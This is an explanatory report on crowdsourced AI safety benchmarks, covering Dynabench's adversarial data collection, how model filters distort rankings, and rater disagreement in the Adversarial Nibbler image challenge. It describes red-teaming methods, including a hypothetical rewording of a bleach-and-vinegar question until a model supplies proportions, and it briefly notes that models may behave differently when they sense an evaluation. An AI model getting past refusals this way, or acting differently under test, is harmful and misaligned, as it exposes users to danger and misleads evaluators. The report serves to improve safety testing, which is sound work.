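# Crowdsourced AI safety benchmarks: risks and safeguards

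## What a crowdsourced safety benchmark is and where it can fail

A benchmark is a set of test cases with a method for scoring the results, which people use to compare AI models. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of five people who build safety benchmarks, defines a safety benchmark as a standardised measure of "a system's propensity to exhibit unsafe behavior", such as producing misinformation or hate speech. A benchmark is crowdsourced when members of the public write the test cases, often in the hope of a prize.

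An item is a single test case, consisting of a prompt or task and the rule for judging the response. Contributors are people outside the organising body who write and submit items. The organiser calls for items, selects among them and runs the benchmark. The developer is the company or group whose model is being tested. The usual headline figure is the unsafe response rate, which is the share of items for which the judges mark the model's response as unsafe. For example, 40 unsafe responses to 1,000 items give a rate of 4%.

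People rely on benchmark results when they decide whether to deploy a model, and those results can mislead them in many ways. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, read the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 distinct ways in which a benchmark could give its users faulty information for a real decision. All 26 carried significant risk on at least one of the five dimensions they scored. These risk scores rest on expert judgement, and five reviewers who separately scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately, so the list of failure modes is more useful than the scores.

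### One item from submission to score

In a hypothetical example, an organiser wants household-safety items in Spanish, and a contributor in Rosario, Argentina, submits the question "Can I mix lavandina and vinegar to get the bathroom really clean?" Lavandina is the Argentine word for bleach, which people in Spain call lejía. Mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas, so the contributor adds a rule that a response is unsafe if it recommends the mixture or gives proportions for it.

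The organiser first puts out a call for items, announcing the topics, languages, rules and rewards. If the call circulates mainly in English among people who already work on AI, or if the reward grows with the number of submissions, the organiser will receive many items from a few places. Benchmark makers in general often use whatever is easy to get. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues, who found convenience sampling in 27% of the benchmarks.

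Contributors then write their prompts, usually trying out drafts on a target model that the organiser provides. The first version of the lavandina question fails because the model responds with a warning about the gas. The contributor then writes that her grandmother always cleaned this way and asks only for the proportions, and the model supplies them. The risk is that she has found a quirk of one model, from which the organiser would learn little about any other.

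Each submission then has to be checked, which may be done by an expert, another contributor or an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an item is valid or a response is unsafe. A checker who doesn't know that lavandina is Argentine Spanish for bleach may take it for a lavender-scented cleaner and reject a valid item. Bad items also get through. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers rated 945 translated prompt pairs and found notable problems or worse in 106 of them, about 11%. They also pointed out that MultiJail, a multilingual set of supposedly unsafe requests, includes a prompt any model should answer, which asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

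The organiser selects the final set from the valid items. Li and colleagues note that benchmark builders often require a minimum level of agreement among raters and drop borderline cases. This gives cleaner labels but removes the cases people disagree about, which account for much of the difficulty of safety.

Publishing a benchmark's items lets other researchers inspect the test and rerun it, but the items also spread across the internet, where developers gather training data. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. The common defence is a held-out set of items that the organiser keeps from developers so that they cannot train or tune models on them. One of the benchmark builders whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought that a prompt stays valid only until its author shares it with anyone. That is probably too strong, but McGregor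 and colleagues make the milder point that a downloadable benchmark is more useful for research, although a private one lasts longer.

For scoring, the organiser puts every item to every model, and a judge marks the responses. LLM judges make this affordable and bring failures of their own. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, a suite of five safety test sets from 2024, tried several models as judges on an especially harmful batch of responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned a usable verdict on only 72.8% of them, mostly because it refused to grade the rest. An organiser who quietly discarded the ungraded responses would be discarding many of the worst ones. (Kaiyom and colleagues chose other judges.)

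Chance also affects benchmark results. If the 1,000 items were a random sample of possible prompts, a measured rate of 4% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way, but crowdsourced items are far from a random sample. Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The last step is renewal, in which the organiser replaces items that have leaked or that every model now passes. Organisers often skip it. Of the five builders interviewed, one updated his benchmark regularly and estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited the cost and the lack of incentive, and one said he had never learned whether anybody was using his benchmark.

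### Why organisers ask the public

A small team writes tests for the dangers it can imagine. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) claims that the list of threats behind a test reflects who drew it up. A team of English speakers in one city will know the local slurs, scams and folk remedies, but is unlikely to think of lavandina, a word for bleach in Argentina.

Translating a benchmark adds languages but keeps the harm categories of its English source, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out. Harms can also change meaning in translation, according to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which draws on a multilingual testing exercise, concludes that prompts should ideally be rewritten in each language with its culture in mind. Even details like English names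 left in a translated prompt made the exercise's tests less effective.

There is decent evidence that the gap is real. *A Translational Note* cites UbuntuGuard, a test set built from queries by 155 African domain experts, whose makers found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. It also cites a finding of up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations of several turns than in single English exchanges. That comparison changes both the language and the number of turns, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives a cleaner example. It reports that two recent guard models, which screen text for harmful content, missed 72% and 77% of implicit hate speech in Hindi written in Latin letters. Many people type Hindi this way every day, but a test-writer who doesn't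 could easily overlook them.

*Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues for open contribution on the grounds that companies cannot test every Mumbai clinic or Montana classroom from a laboratory in San Francisco. The Project runs Weval, an open platform for contributed evaluations. The Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* explains that contributors supply prompts with scoring rubrics, which Weval combines into leaderboards. Weval seeks out doctors and teachers, and the 155 contributors to UbuntuGuard were also experts. An open call with a cash prize may attract quite different people, and the case for local experts does not necessarily apply to them.

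### The state of safety benchmarks in 2026

Organisers also hope that outsiders will find failures nobody has thought of, which existing benchmarks rarely look for. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which they found by keyword search in the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues and among preprints. They kept English-language papers and read them in batches until they stopped finding new patterns.

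| What the benchmark does | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of data | 89% |
| Tests only risks that are already known and understood | 81% |
| Scores mainly by pass or fail | 79% |
| Tests a single exchange rather than a conversation | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions in an established framework, regulation or standard | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 17% |

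Only two of the 210 benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Yu and colleagues say the exact counts are only indicative, since several people did the coding by hand. They also did not record who wrote the items, so the figures describe safety benchmarks in general. Still, the pattern bears directly on crowdsourcing. One of their ten recommendations is to create permanent portals where the public can submit attacks, with validation, version numbers and credit for contributors.

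Such a portal would help with coverage but do little about pass-or-fail scoring, which counts a rude joke and a recipe for chlorine gas as one failure each.

### Items, votes and reports

The public can also help without writing any items. Suppose a website shows the woman in Rosario two unnamed models' replies to her cleaning question, and she clicks on the one she prefers. Many votes like hers produce a ranking of models by preference, which is not the same as safety. She may well prefer the cheerful reply with the recipe to the one with the warning.

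Or she might send the developer a transcript in which its chatbot recommended the mixture. A single report proves that the failure happened, and the developer can fix it. The report doesn't show how often the chatbot fails, because nobody knows how many similar questions it answered well. Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. They also draw mostly on English-language news, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, and so miss many of the same places that benchmarks miss.

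The benchmark tests every model on the same items, which allows a fair comparison but also means that a single bad item distorts every model's score.

### Why harm is hard to check

Checkers can disagree about whether a response is harmful even when the facts are settled. Suppose a model is asked about mixing bleach and vinegar, and replies that the mixture cleans well and smells strong, so the user should open a window. One checker marks this unsafe because the user will follow it and make toxic gas. Another passes it because it includes advice to ventilate the room. A checker can look up the boiling point of a metal to grade an exam question, but no reference book will resolve this disagreement. A more carefully written rule might.

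A builder of a mental-health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm in their own field. He needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to reach acceptable agreement. Most organisers could not do nearly that much for thousands of submissions from strangers.

The interviewees interpreted such disagreement differently. Some saw it as a measurement error that training could remove. One said that safety is subjective, that stereotypes differ across regions, and that a benchmark should cover the full range of views. Yu and colleagues lean towards her view. They cite a study by Ali and colleagues in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and they warn that a majority vote can erase the judgement of the people most exposed to a harm.

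Both camps are probably right about different items. Careless reading causes some disagreement, and training reduces it. But two attentive people with different values will still disagree, and an organiser who publishes a single label has picked a side. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* therefore asks test makers to state who labelled the data, how those people relate to the community concerned, and how they resolved disputes, which takes very little effort.

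### What a low unsafe response rate can mean

A failure rate of 4% may mean that the model is safe or that the items are weak. If half of the 1,000 items are so easy that no current model fails them, all 40 failures come from the other 500, and the failure rate on items that can distinguish between models is 8%. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in HELM Safety. Three of its four sets of harmful requests had average pass rates between 92% and 94% across the models on the leaderboard, and almost every model passed almost every item. Such sets no longer distinguish between good models, though they may still identify a bad one.

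Models can score much lower on harder versions of the same items. When Kaiyom and colleagues added automatically generated attack text to the prompts of HarmBench, the most difficult set in their suite, the scores of nine models fell by 25.9% on average. They state that their suite cannot be used to declare a model safe.

Broken items can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe replies. The credit-card question in MultiJail lowers it, since a helpful answer does no harm. A rule that counts every reply other than a refusal as unsafe would raise it, because a model that explains why nobody should mix bleach and vinegar would fail. Some items measure something other than caution. A quarter of the HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed ask for copyrighted text, and a model that never memorised the text passes without refusing. In their statistical tests, three separate traits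 predicted the models' results clearly better than a single underlying tendency to refuse did.

The model may also have been trained on the test items, a problem called contamination, and have learned the approved response to the lavandina question without becoming more careful about other chemicals. Or it may detect that it is being tested. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns that models may behave differently when the input hints at an evaluation, even if they never mention it. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero, so some test sets include harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

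Even a sound refusal or failure rate is measured per benchmark prompt, and users do not send prompts in the proportions that organisers choose. Yu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused similar shares of a benchmark's prompts on two topics, 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence and extremism. But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries, and violence and extremism only 0.79%. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of prompts the model did not refuse gave an estimated exposure of about 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism, roughly a tenfold difference. These figures are rough because the conversations are not a representative sample and not every unrefused request ends in harm, but better sampling would be unlikely to close a gap of that size.

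## Dynabench: collecting items that defeat a chosen model

The contributor in Rosario kept rewriting her question about bleach until the target model gave her the proportions. Researchers at Facebook AI and several universities developed this approach into a method called dynamic adversarial data collection, and in 2020 Facebook launched a website for it, Dynabench. Most of the early work dealt with language understanding, where people can usually agree on the right answer, so the method's effects are easier to see than in tests of harm.

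### How the loop works

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely true, definitely false or neither. Paid online workers received a passage and a label, and were asked to write a statement that fitted the label but would fool the model.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left with the crowd chanting its name. Asked for a true statement, the worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model wrongly answered that the passage did not settle whether this was true. If the model had been right, the worker would have tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke any tie. The worker earned a bonus for each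 failure that the checkers confirmed.

Only confirmed failures went into the test sets. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data, including items the old model had got right, and started another round against the stronger model. The first target was BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and the later targets were versions of RoBERTa, Facebook's improvement on BERT.

Checking was essential because a model that answers correctly is counted as failing any item with a wrong label. In the second round, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 16.6% of items, but checkers confirmed a model error on only 8.1%, about half as many. An organiser who skipped the checks would fill the test with writers' mistakes. The same problem arises with Humanity's Last Exam.

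*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) described the website, which ran the loop in a browser. It began with inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech, all in English. Models were mastering fixed benchmarks within about a year of publication, and the team hoped that continually updated tests would last longer. These tests would also cost more. An item in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two older inference datasets.

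### Four rounds of hate speech

The hate speech task is the closest of the four to a safety benchmark, although it tests a detector rather than a chatbot. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to write hateful text that the detector would miss or harmless text that it would flag. The team recruited and trained 20 annotators rather than opening the task to the public, paid them £16 an hour and gave them feedback for four months.

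| Dataset and round | Target model | Items | Target's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | BERT | about 19,000 | 18.3% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | about 47,000 | 8.1% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | about 103,000 | 8.6% |
| Hate speech, round 1 | RoBERTa | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| Hate speech, round 2 | RoBERTa | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| Hate speech, round 3 | RoBERTa | 9,950 | 27.8% |
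| Hate speech, round 4 | RoBERTa | 10,152 | 27.7% |

The rates are not comparable between the two datasets, and they are hard to interpret even within one, because they depend on the attackers as well as the model. Vidgen and colleagues think their figures understate the detector's progress, because the annotators became more skilled from round to round. In the third round of Adversarial NLI, the workers received passages from news, fiction and court transcripts as well as Wikipedia, and the overall error rate rose slightly, although it fell to 6.9% on the Wikipedia passages alone.

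Even trained annotators took shortcuts. In the second round, some found a sentence pattern that fooled the detector and submitted it repeatedly with a different group's name each time, so the team banned such templates. Other entries were unrealistic, so from the third round the annotators looked for real hateful posts and wrote altered versions of them. This made the data more realistic but harder to label. Agreement among checkers fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, partly because the later rounds contained more implicit abuse.

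Vidgen and colleagues also kept entries that the detector had classified correctly. In rounds two to four, half of the entries were slightly edited versions of other entries, with the label reversed, for example by changing the target of an insult from black people to the local council. Their test sets are therefore less skewed than those of Adversarial NLI, which contain only examples that the target model got wrong.

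### How the filter distorts rankings

Suppose that models A and B each fail 20% of ordinary items, and that their failures are independent. Contributors write 1,000 items, and the organiser keeps the 200 that A fails. A therefore scores 0% on the kept items. B fails 20% of them, or 40 items, and scores 80%, although the two models are equally good. Even if B failed 40% of ordinary items, twice A's rate, it would still outscore A by 60% to 0%.

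Real models fail many of the same items, which narrows the gap between A and B. If B failed exactly the same items as A, both would score zero. B's lead therefore depends both on how good it is and on how much its mistakes differ from A's.

Adversarial NLI reports two rounds in which the target model scored well below another model. On the first-round test BERT, the target, scored 0%, while RoBERTa with the same task training scored 47.6%. RoBERTa was the better model anyway, but it led by only about four points on an ordinary inference test. In the second round RoBERTa was the target and scored 19.3%, while BERT, with nearly the same training, scored 32.6%. Guessing would give 33%, so BERT had hardly understood the items and led only because it did not share all of RoBERTa's mistakes.

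Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined the effect on a larger scale. They started from four existing test sets instead of hiring writers, and used an algorithm to remove the items that were easy for a given model. They repeated this with 18 different models as the filter. No model rose in the ranking when it was its own filter, and nearly all dropped several places, apart from the weakest, which had no room to fall.

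Stronger filters made the tests harder for almost every model, but the models' ranking depended on which filter was used. On one inference set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. When scores are that close to chance and to each other, a few items can change the ranking. The strong filters also tended to keep items on which the original human labellers had disagreed. In a safety benchmark, which model ranks first would then depend on the most disputed judgements of harm.

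The evidence is more limited for items that people wrote against a live model. Phang and colleagues had two such datasets, and only two of their 18 models had served as targets. They saw the same pattern but did not draw a strong conclusion from it.

### What contributors write when failures pay

The filter also changes what contributors submit. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions against BERT, against another model, ELECTRA, or with no model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that beat it, so a worker who succeeded every time doubled their pay.

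In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, and workers who noticed this switched to questions more likely to earn the bonus. Because assignment was random, this is fairly convincing evidence that the target model and the bonus changed the mix of questions.

Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether such questions make good training data. Models trained on them usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a collection of 12 outside datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions instead.

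That experiment had only one round, but the method's promised benefit comes from repeated rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on just ten passages. They compared training on items written against a model that they retrained after every round, items written against a fixed model, and ordinary items written with no target model. They tested the resulting models on items that experts had written without a model in the loop. Ordinary items worked best for the first four rounds, but by the twentieth, training on items written against the retrained model gave 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary items.

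The updated target also produced more varied items than the fixed one, which is encouraging for organisers who want to discover new failures. But each adversarial item cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and the trained models did no better on outside datasets. Twenty rounds seem to have covered a very small subject thoroughly, but it isn't clear how many a broad subject like safety would need.

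### The objection from Bowman and Dahl

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that failure by current models is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A good test covers the full range of skills that a task requires, but keeping only items that defeat the chosen model removes whatever that model has already mastered, even if it comes up often in real use. This filter also gives developers a reason to build models that are different without being better, for example by avoiding the chosen model's training data so that their model makes different mistakes.

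The first point is especially worrying for safety. Suppose the target model always warns about chlorine gas when someone asks plainly about mixing bleach and vinegar. The test then excludes that question, so another model can answer it with a recipe and lose no marks.

Kiela and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They accepted that unnatural items were a real risk, but argued that the worst case is more interesting than the average one because people will rely on these systems in critical settings. They also thought results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically across models, so dependence on the target was perhaps not yet a big problem. They suggested testing every model on all past rounds and on good fixed tests, so that old weaknesses would not return unnoticed.

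The worst-case argument is stronger for safety than for reading comprehension, because some users do search for wording that gets past a refusal. That is a good reason to collect such items but not to rank models by them, even though a first-round gap of 0% to 47.6% looks large.

Bowman and Dahl suggested keeping ordinary tests for regular use and holding occasional contests to compare how hard people find it to defeat each system. Each model would then have its own attackers. Nie and colleagues had already recorded a similar measure, the number of attempts workers made per passage, which averaged 3.4 in the first round and 6.4 in the second.

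### Remedies and their limits

An organiser can use several target models. If the organiser in the example keeps every item that A or B fails, the test has 360 items. Each model fails 200 of them and scores 44%, so the two tie again. But a third model, C, which also fails 20% of ordinary items, independently of A and B, would score 80%. Using several targets makes the comparison among them fairer, but a new model still has an advantage unless its failures resemble theirs.

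Mixing in unfiltered items only partly offsets the bias against A if the organiser reports a single score. If 500 unfiltered items are added to the 200 that A failed, A passes 400 of the 700 (57%) while B passes 560 (80%). It would be better to publish the two sets separately, rank the models on the unfiltered items and use the others to study failures.

Organisers can also break down results by target model, so that readers see which scores come from items collected against the model being scored. Phang and colleagues advise against judging a test's difficulty by the target model's own score. They found a tendency to select disputed items with every model they tried, and warn that combining several filters would not remove it.

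### What became of the platform and the method

In a blog post, *Dynaboard* (2021), Facebook AI promised benchmarks that "won't saturate", meaning that they would keep separating good models from better ones. The new system, which Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues described in a paper also called *Dynaboard* (2021), ran submitted models in the cloud so that nobody had to rely on developers' own scores. *Dynatask* (2022), a framework for creating new tasks, followed. Facebook then passed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its hardware benchmarks, and the old code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, now directs visitors to the new one. MLCommons widened the aim to benchmarking datasets and training methods as well as models, and the platform later hosted Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge on unsafe images.

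The full loop has not become standard practice, and most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed still used fixed data. One obstacle is that contributors now often write against commercial models, which an organiser cannot retrain between rounds. Another is that a chatbot's free-text reply has no fixed label, so a person or an LLM judge has to decide on the spot whether it is unsafe. The original tasks had fixed labels, and the website could immediately show a contributor whether the model was wrong. Nie and colleagues and Kiela and colleagues both left free-text replies for later research.

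No one has settled how to make benchmarks last, either. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) were still investigating which design choices affect how long benchmarks stay useful. The error rates of BERT and RoBERTa are now only of historical interest. But organisers still let contributors try draft items on a live model and keep the ones it fails, and this step biases the ranking.

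## Adversarial Nibbler: deciding whether a submitted item shows harm

In July 2023, researchers from Google, MLCommons and several universities opened the Adversarial Nibbler challenge on the Dynabench website, inviting the public to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. In a typical entry, the prompt mentions red paint or ketchup and the picture shows something that looks like blood. Unlike the items in Dynabench's early tasks, these pictures have no fixed labels, so someone has to decide whether each one is harmful.

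*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which lasted until October 2023. Text filters often miss prompts that look safe but produce harmful images, and people can type them without meaning any harm.

### How a submission earned points

A contributor typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five models (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion), in random order and without the models' names. After choosing a harmful picture, the contributor answered four questions: what trick the prompt used, what wording would honestly describe the picture, what kind of harm it showed, and which group of people it targeted.

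Five raters from a pool of 14 professionals trained in safety policy judged each submission. Contributors on Dynabench usually check each other's work, but Adversarial Nibbler's organisers thought it unethical to make people look at strangers' disturbing pictures as a condition of taking part. They accepted that the professionals were probably a less diverse group than the contributors. To check the raters, they included items with known answers, which made up 10% of each rater's items. The raters judged 92% of the pictures and 82% of the prompts in these items correctly.

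Contributors earned 0.2 points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, up to one point per submission. The organisers multiplied the total by a creativity score, which rewarded variety in tricks, harms, targeted groups and wording. They offered a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop, but no cash prize.

Under this scoring, a picture that all five raters judged harmful earned five times as many points as one that only one rater judged harmful, which gave contributors a reason to avoid disputed harms. But they lost no points for rejected submissions, so they had little reason to hold back doubtful ones.

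Adversarial Nibbler asked for safe prompts paired with unsafe pictures. If a prompt or picture counts as safe when at least three raters called it safe, the figures in Quaye and colleagues' paper imply that only about 31% of submissions met that requirement. In nearly half of submissions, the prompt itself did not count as safe.

### One person's share

In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. The median contributor submitted three pairs. One person submitted 566, about 37% of the total, after trying about 7,161 prompts.

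To keep this person from dominating their analysis, Quaye and colleagues randomly drew 147 of the person's 566 pairs and left out the rest, which cut the person's share from 37% to about 13%. They repeated the analysis ten times with fresh draws so that the results would not depend on which pairs they kept.

The limit of 147 was the average number of submissions per contributor plus two standard deviations. This is a common rule for outliers, but the outlying contributor raised both the average and the standard deviation. A rough calculation suggests that the limit would have been 60 or 70 if it had been set without this contributor's data. The published counts of harm types also seem to be uncorrected, since their percentages are only possible if the counts cover nearly all 1,518 pairs.

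The imbalance remains in the full set that people download. A model that failed every item and then learned to resist this one person's prompts would cut its unsafe response rate from 100% to 63%. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) later mapped Nibbler prompts by similarity of meaning. They found that a large part of the collection, mostly from one contributor, lay far from anything in their own data. Organisers could avoid the problem by limiting how many of each person's items enter the final set.

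### 407 claims of bias

The contributors and the raters agreed well about sexual content and badly about stereotypes.

| Who saw this harm in the picture | Stereotypes or bias | Hate or harassment | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor | 407 | 36 | 322 | 821 |
| At least one of five raters | 150 | 119 | 386 | 828 |
| At least two raters | 22 | 14 | 267 | 792 |
| At least three raters | 3 | 4 | 214 | 769 |

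The raters' counts cover the whole set, including pictures that contributors had put in another category, so a rater's count can exceed the contributors'. A majority of raters therefore agreed with at most three of the 407 claims of bias, or less than 1%.

The form may explain some of this gap. Raters named the type of harm they saw only if they had judged the picture unsafe or were unsure. Those who judged it safe instead explained why someone else might find it unsafe. A rater who noticed a stereotype but thought it too mild to be unsafe could mention it in that explanation, but it would probably not appear in these counts.

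Contributors also saw more pictures than raters did. A contributor who asked for a scientist might get 12 pictures of white men, which together show a stereotype. The rater saw only the one picture that the contributor had picked, which could not show the stereotype on its own. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover harm in single pictures, not harm that shows up across many.

### Overclaiming or missed harm

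Contributors may have claimed harm too readily, since doubtful submissions carried no penalty, or the raters may have missed harm that people with other backgrounds would recognise. Quaye and colleagues favour an explanation closer to the second. Later researchers showed the same pictures to a more varied group.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 Nibbler pairs on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. The researchers favoured pairs on which the trained raters had disagreed with each other or with the contributor, so the results describe disputed items and not the whole collection.

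A majority of the trained raters had called 24% of these pairs unsafe. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), a first analysis of the same data, reported that the diverse group judged another 25% unsafe that most trained raters had called safe. The gap was widest for bias, but the trained raters were stricter about some violent pictures.

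This is decent evidence that the trained raters missed something, because the new raters earned nothing by finding harm. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers used the higher of each person's two ratings, which pushes the result towards "unsafe".

There is also some evidence of overclaiming. The average rating for personal harm was only about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the 5,372 comments that the diverse raters left. Many comments described stereotypes or possible harm to other people, but others were about distorted faces or pictures that didn't match the prompt, flaws that can be unsettling without being safety failures.

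Even if the trained raters missed harm, their backgrounds may not be the main reason. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five people from one ethnic group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 pictures for bias that the other panels would probably have passed. That is about 6% of the 450 bias items, which matters but is much smaller than the gap between 407 and 3.

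Agreement among all the diverse raters was only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. It was about as low among raters of the same gender, age group or ethnicity, at 0.23 to 0.27, though young Black raters agreed somewhat more, at 0.33.

The trained raters' instructions probably account for more of the gap, since those raters applied a written policy while the diverse raters gave their own opinions. But nobody recorded the trained raters' demographics, so Rastogi and colleagues could not separate the effect of training from that of background. An organiser who recruits a more varied panel but gives it the same narrow policy may see little change.

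Trained raters can also be stricter than the public, so organisers should not assume they are always too lenient. In their 2024 analysis, Rastogi and colleagues note that expert labels in an earlier dataset of chatbot conversations leaned more towards "unsafe" than the public's ratings did. Most safety benchmarks test text, so the finding that the two groups disagree is more likely to apply to them than the finding about which group is more lenient.

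### What each rule would keep

A majority rule keeps an item if at least three of five raters confirm the harm. This rule would keep 769 items for sexual content, 214 for violence, and only seven for stereotypes and hate together when applied to the harm labels in the first round. The resulting benchmark would barely test for bias, although contributors reported bias in more than a quarter of their submissions.

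A one-rater rule would keep 150 labels for bias, but it would also add many mistaken ones. Suppose that each rater wrongly flags 8% of harmless pictures, roughly the error rate on the items with known answers, and that these errors are independent. With five raters, 34% of harmless pictures would get at least one flag, while only about 0.5% would get flags from a majority. Adding raters makes the one-rater rule worse, since with 30 raters, 92% of harmless pictures would get at least one flag.

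The choice of voting rule matters less when raters judge only whether a picture is unsafe, without naming the harm. Rastogi and colleagues report the votes for 5,219 Nibbler pairs. Requiring at least one rater to call the picture unsafe would keep 3,451 pairs (66%), requiring a majority would keep 2,785 (53%), and requiring all raters to agree would keep 2,308 (44%). For the other 1,768 pairs, about a third of the total, no trained rater agreed with the contributor that the picture was unsafe.

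The organiser could also keep every prompt-image pair and publish how the votes split. An image that two of five raters call unsafe then stays in the data as a disputed case, whereas a majority rule would label it safe and a one-rater rule would label it unsafe. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), the organisers' original proposal, proposed doing this by releasing the individual ratings without fixing a definition of "safe".

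Publishing the spread of votes seems the best of the three options for disputed harms, since readers can apply their own cut-off and researchers can revisit the minority votes. It does not produce a headline figure by itself, but an organiser who needs one could report the unsafe response rate under two cut-offs to show how much the rate depends on the choice.

None of these rules is enough to score a new model, because the votes apply only to the old pictures. The same prompt will produce a different picture next time, and somebody has to judge that one too. Quaye and colleagues recommend that people check at least a sample of the new pictures, because automatic classifiers often miss harm in them. They also advise against using the Nibbler data to rank models.

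### Contributors and checkers with local knowledge

Nobody from Africa submitted a prompt in the first round, and over 70% of participants came from North America and Europe. The organisers therefore aimed a second round at Sub-Saharan Africa, running it from October 2023 to January 2024. They held online sessions, spoke at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, and ran an event in Lagos.

Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) report in their blog post *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that 83 of the 111 participants came from the region, representing 14 countries, and that the round produced about 3,000 examples. Only about 3% of the prompts used African languages. A trained rater elsewhere would almost certainly judge a picture of a cat's eye harmless, but some participants objected to one because local beliefs link cats with witchcraft and the picture could frighten children.

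Better outreach brings in such items, but someone still has to check them, and Quaye and colleagues had no trained raters in many of the places concerned. The organisers of PLACES, a project described in *Going PLACES*, tried to solve this by working with four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states, Karnataka and Punjab. Students used nearly the same website as in Nibbler, and local faculty members checked their submissions. The project collected 26,139 prompt-image pairs from 524 identified contributors, and stereotypes and bias were the most common harm.

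Students also reported harms outside the standard categories, including pictures that broke religious food rules, showed bad omens, or had a child greet an elder with a handshake instead of touching the elder's feet. Rastogi and colleagues call this "normative dissonance", a mismatch between the harm categories in safety guidelines and a community's own moral boundaries. They leave open what a model should do about it. Refusing to draw a black cat, for example, would satisfy some users who see it as a bad omen but confuse most others.

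Local checkers have the knowledge to recognise these cases, but in PLACES they were not independent. The faculty members who checked the submissions also guided the students, and each of their universities had a contract to deliver 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks, which gave them a reason to accept doubtful items. The students were also younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. A second local panel with no quota could usefully rate a sample of the submissions.

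PLACES gave its Indian participants weekly quotas and fixed pay, which should discourage anyone from flooding the data, but it paid per prompt in Ghana and Nigeria. A processing error removed the contributor's identity from 58% of the Karnataka records, so nobody can fully check how evenly the work was spread there.

### Care for contributors and raters

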